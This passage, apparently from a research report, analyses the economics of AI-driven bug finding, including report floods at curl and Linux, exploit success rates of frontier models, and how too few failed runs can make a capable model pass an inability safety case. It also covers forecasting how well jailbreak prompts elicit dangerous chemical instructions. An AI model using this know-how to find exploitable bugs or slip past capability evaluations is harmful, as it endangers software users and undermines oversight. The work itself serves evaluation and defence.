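The searcher pays for the model, but the software's maintainers, many of them volunteers, often check the reports. Mozilla points out that people can easily and cheaply prompt a model to report a problem, but responding to the report is slow and expensive. The curl project stopped offering rewards for security reports on 1 February 2026 because it was receiving so many worthless ones.

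The quality then improved, but the work did not shrink. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg says that the team now confirms 15 or 16 per cent of reports as vulnerabilities, as many as before AI tools became common, or slightly more. So the team reads six or seven reports for each vulnerability. By May it was getting more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025, according to *The pressure* (2026), by Stenberg. For a real vulnerability, the team has to:

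- verify the claim and assess how serious it is;
- write a fix and find out when the bug entered the code;
- write a public advisory and discuss all this with the person who reported it.

Stenberg was spending almost all his days checking reports, and his wife raised concerns about his working hours for the first time. The curl project then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month, according to Feedbagel's *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026*.

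A correct report can also be worthless because someone else has already sent it. Kernel maintainer Willy Tarreau (user name wtarreau) writes in *Significant raise of reports* (2026) that the Linux kernel's security list received two or three reports a week around 2024 and five to ten a day in early 2026. Most were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. It also began to see duplicates every day, which had never happened before. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*.

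The kernel project has responded by shifting some of the work of checking reports back to the people who search for bugs. Tom's Hardware reports that the project's rules require a test that reproduces the bug, and that people who find bugs with AI tools should send them directly to the relevant maintainers. Anthropic pays outside security firms to check many of its findings before it reports them, though by 22 May 2026 it had also sent 1,129 unchecked reports at maintainers' request. By then, reviewers had assessed little more than a quarter of the 6,202 reports the model rated high or critical. Even so, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

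### Do attackers have to check too?

An attacker needs only one bug that works, but has to find it in the same mixed list of reports. If a list of N reports in random order contains m useful ones, a reader has to read (N + 1) / (m + 1) reports on average to reach the first useful one. The table applies this formula to the 35,000-file example, at $15 a report.

| | To find any real bug | To find one particular bug | To read everything |
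|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered list | 74 reports, $1,100 | 886 reports, $13,300 | 1,770 reports, $26,600 |
| Filtered list | 5 reports, $75 | 55 reports, $820 | 108 reports, $1,600 |

An attacker who can use any of the 21 bugs on the filtered list has to check about a twentieth as many reports as the defender. If only one of the bugs is serious enough, the attacker has to check about half as many. curl is closer to the second case, and someone looking for a serious flaw there would have had to read a great many reports. In May, Stenberg wrote that every vulnerability found in curl in the last few years had been of low or medium severity, and that the last one rated high dated from October 2023.

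Attackers can also use a much stricter filter. Suppose they discard every report without a working crash, which removes half of the real bugs and 99.9 per cent of the false reports. About 12 real bugs and two false reports would remain. A defender who did the same would leave the other real bugs in the software.

Attackers, however, have to check that a bug is useful as well as real. Anthropic spent about $4,000 having Claude Opus 4.6 try to turn the Firefox bugs it had found into attacks. Only two of several hundred attempts worked, with some of the browser's defences switched off. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the test with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. This part of the attacker's checking is becoming much easier to automate.

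Defenders also need time to fix a bug after confirming it. Anthropic estimated in May that it had reported 530 high or critical bugs to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Stenberg thinks this is a good period for attackers, who can find the same bugs with the same tools before projects fix them. curl's next release, due on 14 October 2026, will fix 22 vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the project moved the release forward by a few weeks because one of them is significant.

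## How fast do attempts get cheaper?

The cost of finding a bug with a language model can fall for four reasons. Companies may charge less per token for the same capability, a newer model may need fewer tokens for each run, a better model may find the bug more often, and a better scaffold may make the same model more effective. Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper often combine these changes, though they affect a search differently.

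If each run finds a bug with probability p, the first hit takes 1/p runs on average, so

cost per expected hit = price per token × tokens per run ÷ hit rate

Suppose a run on the theatre's server uses 2 million tokens at $5 per million and finds the reminder bug 1 per cent of the time. Each run costs $10, so finding the bug costs $1,000 on average.

| Change | Price per million tokens | Tokens per run | Hit rate | Cost per expected hit |
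|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 | 2 million | 1% | $1,000 |
| Same capability at half the price | $2.50 | 2 million | 1% | $500 |
| Half the tokens per run | $5 | 1 million | 1% | $500 |
| Model that finds the bug twice as often | $5 | 2 million | 2% | $500 |
| Scaffold that halves tokens and doubles hits | $5 | 1 million | 2% | $250 |

The effects of the four changes multiply, so together they would cut the cost by a factor of 32, to about $31. A scaffold can affect both how many tokens a run uses and how often it succeeds. In Lu and colleagues' tests with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a run with the OpenCode agent cost about a sixth as much as one with the Cybench agent and succeeded twice as often, which explains the elevenfold difference in cost per success.

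A higher price per token can also offset part of the saving from using fewer tokens. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that models needed 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December to reach the same score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. The cost fell only about threefold, so the price per token must have nearly tripled.

A better model may raise the cost of finding easy bugs. In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz tests, Claude Mythos Preview caused a low-tier crash about 2.3 times as often as Claude Opus 4.6. AISLE guessed that Mythos Preview's tokens would cost five times as much as Opus 4.6's. If that is right and both models use the same number of tokens, each low-tier crash costs about twice as much with Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview also took full control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 took control of none.

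Even "price per token" combines several prices. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) calculates what coding agents' runs cost at the list prices of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It finds that, with the model's thinking set low, 90 per cent of the tokens were repeated text, which the provider stores and charges less for. This text made up 27 per cent of the cost. Output was less than 4 per cent of the tokens but 54 per cent of the cost, so halving the output price would save about as much as making all the repeated text free.

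Prices also differ widely between models at any one time. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) lists prices on 6 October 2026 ranging from $0.06 to $10 per million input tokens. On the same data-analysis tasks, a run with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $8.46, about 150 times as much as a run with the Chinese model GLM, which cost $0.055. Switching models can therefore save more than waiting a year for prices to fall, if the cheaper model still finds the bug.

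### Why the price estimates conflict

In 2025, Epoch AI reported the fastest price falls. For each date, it found the cheapest model that reached a given score on one of six benchmarks, then fitted a trend to the prices. For example, matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024. Depending on the benchmark and score, the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. The median was 200 when the analysis included only data since January 2024.

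Epoch AI's data end in February 2025 and exclude reasoning models such as o3, which use so many tokens to reason before they answer that their price per token is misleading. The estimate is therefore a poor fit for bug finding, much of which is done with reasoning models.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, included reasoning models and calculated the cost of running each model on a whole benchmark. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of about 5 a year on the science questions and 12 a year on a mathematics test. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair faults in real open-source programs, it fell by a factor of 4.7 a year. But that estimate is based on 13 data points, and its 90 per cent interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a 47 per cent rise a year.

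Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why they found prices falling more slowly than Epoch AI did. They counted the extra tokens that newer models use, studied a later period, and had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. They also found that the price fell fastest for high scores. On the science questions, it fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest-scoring group of models and 1.7 a year for the lowest. A capability that models have only just reached may therefore get cheaper quickly at first.

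Over the same period, running the best available model on these benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. The best score can cost more even while token prices fall. If prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the best score costs ten times as much as before. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that costs per task have risen because models now complete longer tasks. It estimates that on the longest tasks models can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, they cost about 3 per cent as much as a person would, and that this share has not grown.

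*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that prices fell much more slowly. Zhu estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores, then calculated how the price of a given capability changed across all the models on sale. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token for a given capability fell by about 40 per cent a year, a factor of 1.7, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. Companies barely changed the prices of existing models, so the decline came when new models arrived. By the central estimate, all of it happened in 2025.

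A searcher can choose the cheapest model that is good enough instead of paying the average price. But the lowest price also fell slowly in Zhu's data. It fell by a factor of 1.6 a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and by a factor of 2.3 a year among those above the 75th percentile. This method is close to Epoch AI's, so the results probably differ largely because of the later period and the choice of capability levels.

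Zhu's data can't show whether the price per completed task rose or fell, because every interval includes both. Zhu also applied token counts from a single mid-2026 measurement to earlier months. Emberson and Roodman (2026), whom Zhu cites, estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. They compare models at different reasoning settings and token budgets. A September 2026 Epoch AI article gives the same figure, but Roodman co-wrote it, so it isn't independent support. Zhu's task data include only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, too few to test their result.

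| What the estimate measures | Source | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price per token for a given score | Epoch AI | to February 2025 | falls 50 times (median) |
| Cost of a given benchmark score | Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | falls 5 to 12 times |
| Cost of completing tasks | Emberson and Roodman | since 2023 | falls 13 times |
| Price per token for a given capability | Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | falls 1.7 times |
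| Cost of running the best model on a benchmark | Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | rises 3 to 18 times |

Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that prices halve in about 1.1 years for economy models and 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, but follow almost no trend for flagship models. Someone who always uses a flagship model to search for bugs may therefore see no fall in price.

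For bug finding, the cost of a completed task is a better guide than the price of a token, because agents' runs vary widely in length. SWE-bench Verified is the most similar benchmark, since the agent has to find the right place in a real codebase, but the agent starts with a description of the fault, which a bug finder doesn't have. None of these estimates covers searches in which nearly every run fails. Most of the evidence since 2025 fits costs falling by a factor of 2 to 13 a year, and a factor of 50 now looks too fast to plan on.

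### A $20,000 campaign in two years

The table applies different rates to Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, which cost just under $20,000 for about a thousand runs.

| Yearly fall | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | $12,000 | $7,000 |
| 3 times | $6,700 | $2,200 |
| 10 times | $2,000 | $200 |
| 50 times | $400 | $8 |

The bottom-right figure of $8 for a thousand runs, or 0.8 cents a run, is hard to believe. The agents in Lu and colleagues' tests used about 3.9 million tokens per run, which would cost 23 cents even at $0.06 per million, the lowest input price in *Same Context, Different Agents*. Discounts for repeated text would lower that, but reaching 0.8 cents would probably also require much shorter runs.

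The projection assumes that someone will sell, at the lower price, a model that is as good as Mythos Preview at finding bugs. A cheaper model with the same benchmark scores might be worse at finding subtle bugs. If its hit rate were half as high, a tenfold fall in the cost of a run would cut the cost of a hit only fivefold. The projection also assumes that the code stays the same. Developers fix bugs reported from earlier searches, so a later campaign of a thousand runs would probably find fewer.

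A searcher could instead keep spending $20,000, which would pay for 10,000 runs after a tenfold fall in price. That gives ten times as many chances to find any particular bug, but the total number of bugs found would not rise tenfold. If each doubling of the runs adds about the same number of new bugs, as Böhme and Falk found for fuzzing, ten times as many runs would add only a little over three times as many new bugs as one doubling.

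### Has the same bug become cheaper to find?

Nobody seems to have measured how much compute successive models need to find the same bug in the same scaffold. The closest comparison is between two searches for the Kerberos bug in ksmbd. In May 2025, Heelan gave o3 all the command handlers, and it found the bug in one of 100 runs, using about 10 million input tokens per success. Three months later, noperator's pipeline sent GPT-5 mini 217 candidates of about 1,800 tokens each, or roughly 400,000 tokens in total, and found the bug every time.

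That is about 25 times fewer input tokens per hit, but the ratio is very uncertain because it depends on o3's single hit. Most of the gain may have come from noperator's scaffold, which narrowed the search before any model read the code. When given only the login handler, o3 needed about 340,000 tokens per hit, slightly fewer than the pipeline, but Heelan had to know which handler to choose.

AISLE claims a cost difference of more than 100 times between Mythos Preview, which first found the 17-year-old FreeBSD bug, and gpt-5.4-nano, which found it later. AISLE ran its tests in the same month that Anthropic announced its results, so the difference doesn't show costs falling over time. Anthropic hasn't published the cost of its FreeBSD search. AISLE says it spent under $100 on models in total, including the scan of the whole kernel. As a rough estimate, if one such scan finds this bug two times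 in three, finding it with the small model would cost less than $150 on average, not counting the cost of checking the reports. The bug is a simple overflow, so a subtle one could cost far more.

### How soon open-weight models follow

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The developer then can't limit how many runs a user makes, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. How quickly open-weight models catch up therefore affects how soon people can run large searches for bugs without a provider's permission.

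*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), puts two leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short security tasks, which covered several skills, including finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

- GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from four months earlier.
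- DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from five months earlier.

AISI also tested the models on a simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't among the best models at the time. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulations than short tasks. In 2025, it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

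The open-weight models also cost less on the same tasks. AISI compared costs at the developers' advertised prices on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | 2.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | 45 times |

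These figures are the best available evidence on falling costs for security work because they hold the task and the success rate fixed, but they don't give a usable trend. Scaled up to a year, the GLM-5.2 figure implies that costs fall about 15-fold, and the DeepSeek figure about 9,000-fold. The difference is mostly due to DeepSeek's low prices. In the network simulation, 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's tokens were thus about 71 times cheaper than Opus 4.5's, but its completed tasks were only 45 times cheaper. If the mix of tokens was similar in both tests, DeepSeek used about 60 per cent more tokens per task.

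If the lag is four to seven months, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warns against such predictions because Mythos Preview was one of the largest jumps in security skills it had seen. A later test by AISI and its US counterpart supports the warning. In that test, The Decoder reports, the open-weight Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models on offensive security tasks, including building exploits for known flaws in Chrome. Building exploits is a different skill from finding bugs, so the lag in bug finding may be shorter or longer.

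Someone who downloads a model and keeps using it also benefits less from falling prices, because the model doesn't improve and running it gets cheaper mainly through better hardware and software. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the hardware cost of a given amount of computing falls by about 30 per cent a year. To get the larger savings, the searcher has to keep switching to newer models.

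### Costs that fall more slowly

Falling token prices do little to reduce the cost of human checking. Suppose the OpenBSD campaign produced 40 reports, and an analyst paid $60 an hour spent two hours on each. The table shows the effect if the cost of model use falls tenfold each year.

| | Model use | Human checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $20,000 | $4,800 | $24,800 |
| After one year | $2,000 | $4,800 | $6,800 |
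| After two years | $200 | $4,800 | $5,000 |

Model use becomes a hundred times cheaper in two years, but the whole search becomes only five times cheaper. If the searcher spends the savings on more runs, there are more reports and checking them costs more. Better models could do some of the checking, but people would still have to check the reports that the models can't confirm or rule out.

Test environments also cost money, because an agent that confirms bugs needs machines on which to build, run and crash the program. Language models accounted for less than a quarter of the cost of DARPA's contest final, so a tenfold fall in their price would have reduced the total by only about a fifth.

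Access to the target may not get any easier. Anyone can download the Linux kernel and test it as often as they like, but a company's private code or a medical device is harder to get. An outsider without a copy of the theatre's server could only send requests to the live one, which might block them after a few hundred. Cheaper tokens would let the outsider's model think longer about each reply, but wouldn't get it more replies.

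## When does a failed search show inability?

A developer may argue that a model is safe to release because it can't do something dangerous. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call this an inability argument. They compare it to saying that a robber won't steal a diamond because the robber is an infant who can't walk yet. Inability is one of four kinds of argument they describe for making a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular use. The others are control (safeguards prevent the harm), trustworthiness (the system could cause harm but won't) and deference (a credible AI adviser vouches for the system).

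The argument starts with a red team (people who play attackers), which lists the ways someone could cause harm with the model. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are safe tests that the model would pass if it could cause those harms. The developer trains the model on examples of success and shows that it still fails. The developer also has to argue that the model will stay incapable while it is in use, and that the red team is about as good at devising strategies as real attackers.

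*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies these steps to cyberattacks. In its main example, a "technical non-expert" uses a model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag puzzles, such as identifying which file contains a vulnerability. The developer has to show that the model doesn't raise the non-expert's score to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". The template also lists ways the argument could fail, such as evaluators under commercial pressure choosing tasks that the model does badly on.

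The weak step in an inability argument is inferring from failed tests that a model can't do the task with an attacker's resources. Clymer and colleagues require that the model would fail even with "substantial computation resources", but don't say how much that is. Goemans and colleagues define thorough testing as using good prompts, tools, scaffolds and extra training, but don't specify the number of attempts. That number matters a great deal when success is rare. A model that succeeds in 0.1 per cent of attempts will probably fail ten times in a row, but an attacker who can buy a thousand attempts would get one success on average.

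### A claim with its conditions

A claim that a model can't find bugs is testable only if it specifies the bugs, the help the model gets, the attacker's budget and an end date. For the theatre's server, the claim might be: "Until the end of 2027, someone with the source code, this scaffold, no hints and $10,000 has less than a 50% chance of finding the reminder bug with this model."

Changing any of these conditions can change the answer. The reminder bug depends on two files, so failing to find it is weak evidence that a model would miss a simple overflow visible in a few lines. Hints also affect the result. The models Semgrep tested usually found the OpenBSD bug when given the function, but almost never when given the file. Since an attacker can try many plausible hints, a claim of inability should cover every prompt someone could write without knowing the bug.

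A regulator would probably care more about a broader claim, such as "the model can't find any bug that lets a stranger take over the server." That claim is harder to test because nobody knows how many such bugs exist. The "even chance" threshold is also a choice, and someone worried about severe harm would set it much lower.

### How many failures are enough?

An attacker with budget B can pay for B/c runs if each run costs c. The attacker has an even chance of finding a given bug when (1 − p)^(B/c) = 0.5, where p is the hit rate. For small p, the solution is

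p ≈ 0.69c/B

because ln 0.5 is about −0.69. An evaluator needs about 3/p failed runs to exclude a hit rate of p with 95 per cent confidence, which in this case is

3B/(0.69c)

Each of these runs also costs c, so the total cost is 3B/0.69, or about 4.3B. If the evaluator and the attacker pay the same price per run, the evaluator has to spend about 4.3 times the attacker's budget, whatever that price is.

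An attacker with $10,000 can afford 500 runs at $20 each. A hit rate of 0.14 per cent per run would give the attacker an even chance of at least one hit. To rule out a hit rate that high, the evaluator needs about 2,160 failed runs, which cost about $43,000.

To support a claim of inability, a tester needs far more runs than the attacker can afford. After 500 failures, the hit rate could still be 0.6 per cent, which would give an attacker a 95 per cent chance of success in 500 runs. A hundred failures, like Claude Sonnet 3.5's on the Kerberos bug, exclude only hit rates above about 3 per cent. They support the claim only for attackers who can afford no more than 23 runs, at a cost of $460.

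| Attacker's budget | Chance of success to rule out | Failed runs needed | Evaluator's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $460 | 50% | 100 | $2,000 |
| $10,000 | 50% | 2,160 | $43,000 |
| $10,000 | 10% | 14,200 | $284,000 |
| $10,000 | 1% | 149,000 | $3 million |
| $1 million | 50% | 216,000 | $4.3 million |

OpenAI spent $1.2 million on its search of the Linux kernel, so a budget of $1 million is realistic for a large organisation. Counting failed runs is too expensive a way to show that a model is useless to an attacker with that budget, at least for bugs where each run costs $20.

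The factor of 4.3 changes if the evaluator and the attacker pay different prices. A developer that runs its own model pays only for compute. If compute costs a quarter of the list price that the attacker pays, the developer has to spend only about 1.1 times the attacker's budget.

The failed runs also have to be on the same bug. If an evaluator divides 2,160 runs equally among 20 bugs, each bug gets 108, and 108 failures exclude only hit rates above 2.7 per cent. If one bug has that rate and the model can't find the others, an attacker who divides 500 runs equally among the 20 would have an even chance of finding it. An attacker who happened to use all 500 on the right code would almost certainly find it.

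### When a result expires

Suppose the price of a run falls from $20 to $2 after the evaluator has completed the 2,160 failed runs. The attacker's $10,000 now pays for 5,000 runs. At a hit rate of 0.14 per cent, which the test only just excluded, the attacker would have a 99.9 per cent chance of success. The test no longer supports the claim, even though the model is the same. The old failures still count, so the evaluator needs about 19,400 more failed runs to support the claim again, which would cost about $39,000 at the new price.

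How soon this happens depends on why runs get cheaper. The largest savings come from switching to newer models, but a claim of inability is about one particular model, so those savings don't help test it. If the cost of running an unchanged model falls by 30 per cent a year, as hardware costs have, a tenfold fall takes about six and a half years, though a company can cut its prices at any time.

A better scaffold can also quickly make a result out of date. Suppose the attacker's scaffold costs a sixth as much per run as the evaluator's and succeeds twice as often, as OpenCode does compared with the Cybench agent. The attacker could then have a more than 99 per cent chance of finding the theatre's bug.

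An evaluator can allow for falling prices by doing more runs at the start. The table shows what it would cost to support the claim about the $10,000 attacker for a year.

| Yearly fall in the cost of a run | Attacker's runs after a year | Failed runs needed now | Cost now |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 2,160 | $43,000 |
| 30 per cent | 714 | 3,090 | $62,000 |
| 3 times | 1,500 | 6,480 | $130,000 |
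| 10 times | 5,000 | 21,600 | $432,000 |

Safety cases in other industries already allow for this kind of change. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes the safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of a system's development until its retirement. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to reassess an AI system before anyone extends its period of use, and auditors to withdraw approval if the argument stops holding. For a search, the evaluator could state, for example, that the claim holds only while a run costs at least $20.

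Goemans and colleagues' template includes a plan for revising the argument when the threats change and another for taking the model offline in an emergency. They note that nobody can effectively take a model offline once its weights are released, so the safety case for such a model needs more foresight.

### What published evaluations test

Evaluators usually make far fewer attempts per task than an inability claim about a single bug would need.

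| Test | Attempts per task | Highest hit rate compatible with no successes |
|---|---|---|
| *CTFusion* (2026) | 3 | 63% |
| AISI's comparison of open-weight models | 5 | 45% |
| *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) | 12 | 22% |
| Heelan's ksmbd test | 100 | 3% |

Most of these tests are meant to compare models, and these numbers are reasonable for that because chance variation averages out over many tasks. But five failures on one task show very little about whether the model can do that task.

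Evaluators can also stop each run too early. In *CTFusion*, running out of budget was one of the most common reasons agents failed. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests, run with the evaluation company Irregular, that let models use up to 50 million tokens per run. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same amount. The average run at the highest limit cost around $10.

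AISI used a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it measured how fast models improve at short security tasks. It acknowledged that this limit artificially lowers success rates, but without it models did so well that AISI couldn't calculate the trend. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80 per cent success rate on tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours.

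No model completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network with a budget below 30 million tokens. On that simulation and another of an industrial system, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. AISI also reported that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. A failure at the limit is therefore weak evidence that the model would fail with more tokens.

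But a longer run isn't always a better use of tokens than several short ones. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. If both figures are for the same task, 25 short runs use as many tokens as one long run and have a 72 per cent chance of at least one success. However, if a task always takes more than 10 million tokens, the short runs will never succeed.

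Irregular's solution is to measure the cost per success at several run lengths. An attacker would choose the length with the lowest cost per success, so an evaluator should use the run cost and hit rate at that length. However, the cost per success is unknown when every run fails.

### Learning more from fewer runs

Evaluators can learn something from failed runs by giving partial credit for intermediate steps. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) found that software could detect completed steps in agents' logs even when few agents completed the whole task. The results depend on how well people define the steps.

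For instance, an evaluator could look at a hundred failed runs on the theatre's server and count how often the model opened the reminder file and how often it suspected a problem there. If it never opened the file, it was probably far from finding the bug. If it opened the file in 30 runs and suspected the reminder routine in ten, a slightly better prompt might be enough for it to find the bug. Clymer and colleagues call the gap between what a model can do and what the dangerous task requires a margin of safety. Partial credit helps evaluators judge this margin but doesn't measure how often the model would find the bug.

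#### Multiplying the steps

The milestone method, which Mary Phuong and colleagues proposed in 2024, estimates a hit rate. The evaluator divides the task into steps and starts the model at each step with the earlier ones already completed. Multiplying the success rates gives the chance of completing the whole task. Suppose the model opens both of the theatre's files in 20 per cent of runs, identifies the connection in 5 per cent of runs that start with both files open, and confirms the bug in 10 per cent of runs that start with a suspected bug. The estimated hit rate is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. An evaluator could measure each step with a few hundred runs, whereas a test of the whole task would succeed only once in a thousand runs on average.

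Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked the method on ten tasks, mostly with GPT-4o, using 100 full runs of each task and 100 runs of each step. When they counted a full run as a success only if the model completed every step in the prescribed order, the estimates were accurate for all but one task. When they counted any correct final answer, the estimates were consistently too low, and the true rate was outside the 97.5 per cent interval for seven of the ten tasks. The models had found routes that the steps didn't include. A model could likewise bypass the steps on the theatre's server by sending random bookings and cancellations until the server crashed, without reading either file.

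Low estimates are the dangerous kind of error in an inability argument, because they make a capable model look safe.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) found in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that when a model fails every run at every step, what evaluators can conclude depends heavily on whether an attacker can save partial progress. They used one of Phuong and colleagues' tests, in which two early Gemini models each failed all ten runs at each of four steps. They then calculated, with 97.5 per cent confidence, how many attempts (each one try at one step) an attacker could make before the chance of completing the task exceeded 1 per cent.

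If any failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, 185 attempts are needed, compared with only 10 if the attacker keeps every completed step. Ten failures at each step are compatible with a success rate of about 8.8 per cent at every step. At that rate, an attacker who has to start again has about a 0.006 per cent chance on each full try of getting the four successes in a row that are needed, while one who saves progress can get the four successes in any of the attempts.

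Bug searches can often save progress. In OpenAI's Linux search, each group of agents passed its suspected bugs to the next, so a suspected bug wasn't lost when an attempt to confirm it failed. The smaller figure is the better guide for a search like that. Both figures also assume that the model does no better in a real attack than it did from the prepared starting points, an assumption that can't be checked with this test.

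#### Giving the model help

In Phuong and colleagues' other method, expert best-of-N, a human expert helps the model through a task it can't complete alone. At each step, the model writes several possible next actions. The evaluator ranks them by how likely the model was to write them, and the expert picks the first one that seems useful. Choosing the action in position i multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)).

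Each step halves the estimate, even if the expert always picks the model's first choice. A ten-step task would therefore get an estimated success rate of 0.1 per cent even though the model needed no help. Højmark and colleagues found that this method underestimated the success rate on every task and that its estimates had little relation to the true rates, so it isn't a sound basis for claiming that a model can't do a task.

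Graded hints seem more useful for finding bugs. The evaluator tests the model on the vulnerable function alone, then on the file, the subsystem and the whole codebase. Suppose a model fails in all 40 runs on the function, which would cost about $28 at Vidoc Security's price of 70 cents a run. That excludes hit rates above 7 per cent when the model is given the function. If only 1 per cent of unguided runs examine that function closely, the unguided hit rate is at most about 0.07 per cent, below the 0.14 per cent threshold for the $10,000 attacker. The evaluator would still need several hundred unguided runs to measure how often the model examines the function closely, but far fewer than 2,160.

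This reasoning assumes that a model does at least as well when given only the function as when it finds the function itself. That assumption would fail for the OpenBSD bug if the model first had to see how the rest of the networking code numbers its data. Hints can also distract a model, as AISLE's hint about the arithmetic may have done. Evaluators should test models with several different hints and with no hint, then use the highest hit rate.

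#### Forecasting from the best prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) relies on some prompts being much more likely than others to produce a harmful answer. The researchers measure this probability for each prompt in a small sample, then use the ten highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set of prompts.

Suppose the best prompt in a hundred works one time in a million, and the best in a thousand works one time in 10,000. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from six to four. In the pattern that Jones and colleagues found, it would keep falling by about a third each time the number of prompts rises tenfold. The best of 10,000 prompts would then work about 0.2 per cent of the time, and the best of 100,000 about 1.7 per cent.

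Researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast how effective the most effective prompt would be in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and were too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler statistical method's forecasts were too low 72 per cent of the time.

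A tenfold error is large for an inability claim, since attackers could be almost certain to succeed where the forecast showed a safe margin. The forecast also depends on only ten prompts and assumes that attackers draw their prompts from the same source as the evaluator and don't learn from their failures.

The method would be hard to apply to bug searches. Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a particular short answer directly from the model, even when it was one in a million. An agent's run has thousands of steps and can report the same bug in many different words, so an evaluator would have to measure most hit rates by running the agent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents a way to estimate very small probabilities by sampling the model's internal activity, and suggests using the results in Jones and colleagues' forecasts.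 Nobody seems to have tried either method on bug finding.

### Does any number of failures count?

Calling a model "unable" to find a bug is meaningful only if the number of attempts is limited. If each run has even a tiny chance of success, an attacker with unlimited attempts would eventually find the bug, even with a program that types random characters.

One reply is to compare the model with an attacker's other options at the same cost. If the attacker could already find the bug for $6,000 by other means, a model that needs $100,000 adds little danger. This comparison also gives the evaluator a sensible budget to test. Suppose an expert paid $60 an hour has an even chance of finding a bug in 100 hours, at a cost of $6,000. The same money pays for 300 model runs at $20 each, so about 1,300 failed runs, costing $26,000, would show that the model is no cheaper than the expert. Goemans and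 colleagues' template includes a similar comparison, based on whether the model raises a non-expert to the level of an apprentice.

There is little data for such comparisons. Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* uses AISI's results to compare Claude Opus 4.6 with a person in the simulated attack on a company network. The model's best run cost about $80 and took ten hours to do work that would take a person about six. At $60 an hour, the person would cost $360, about 4.5 times as much. But an attacker would also have to pay for the worse runs.

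The $20,000 that Anthropic spent on OpenBSD would pay for about 333 hours of an analyst's time, or eight weeks. Nobody has measured how long an analyst would need to find the 27-year-old bug, and nobody has fairly compared language models with fuzzers. An ordinary fuzzer found more than half of the planted bugs in DARPA's contest, so a language model may add little for many bugs. But finding bugs like the Linux one that Google's fuzzer missed for years could be enormously expensive with fuzzing alone.

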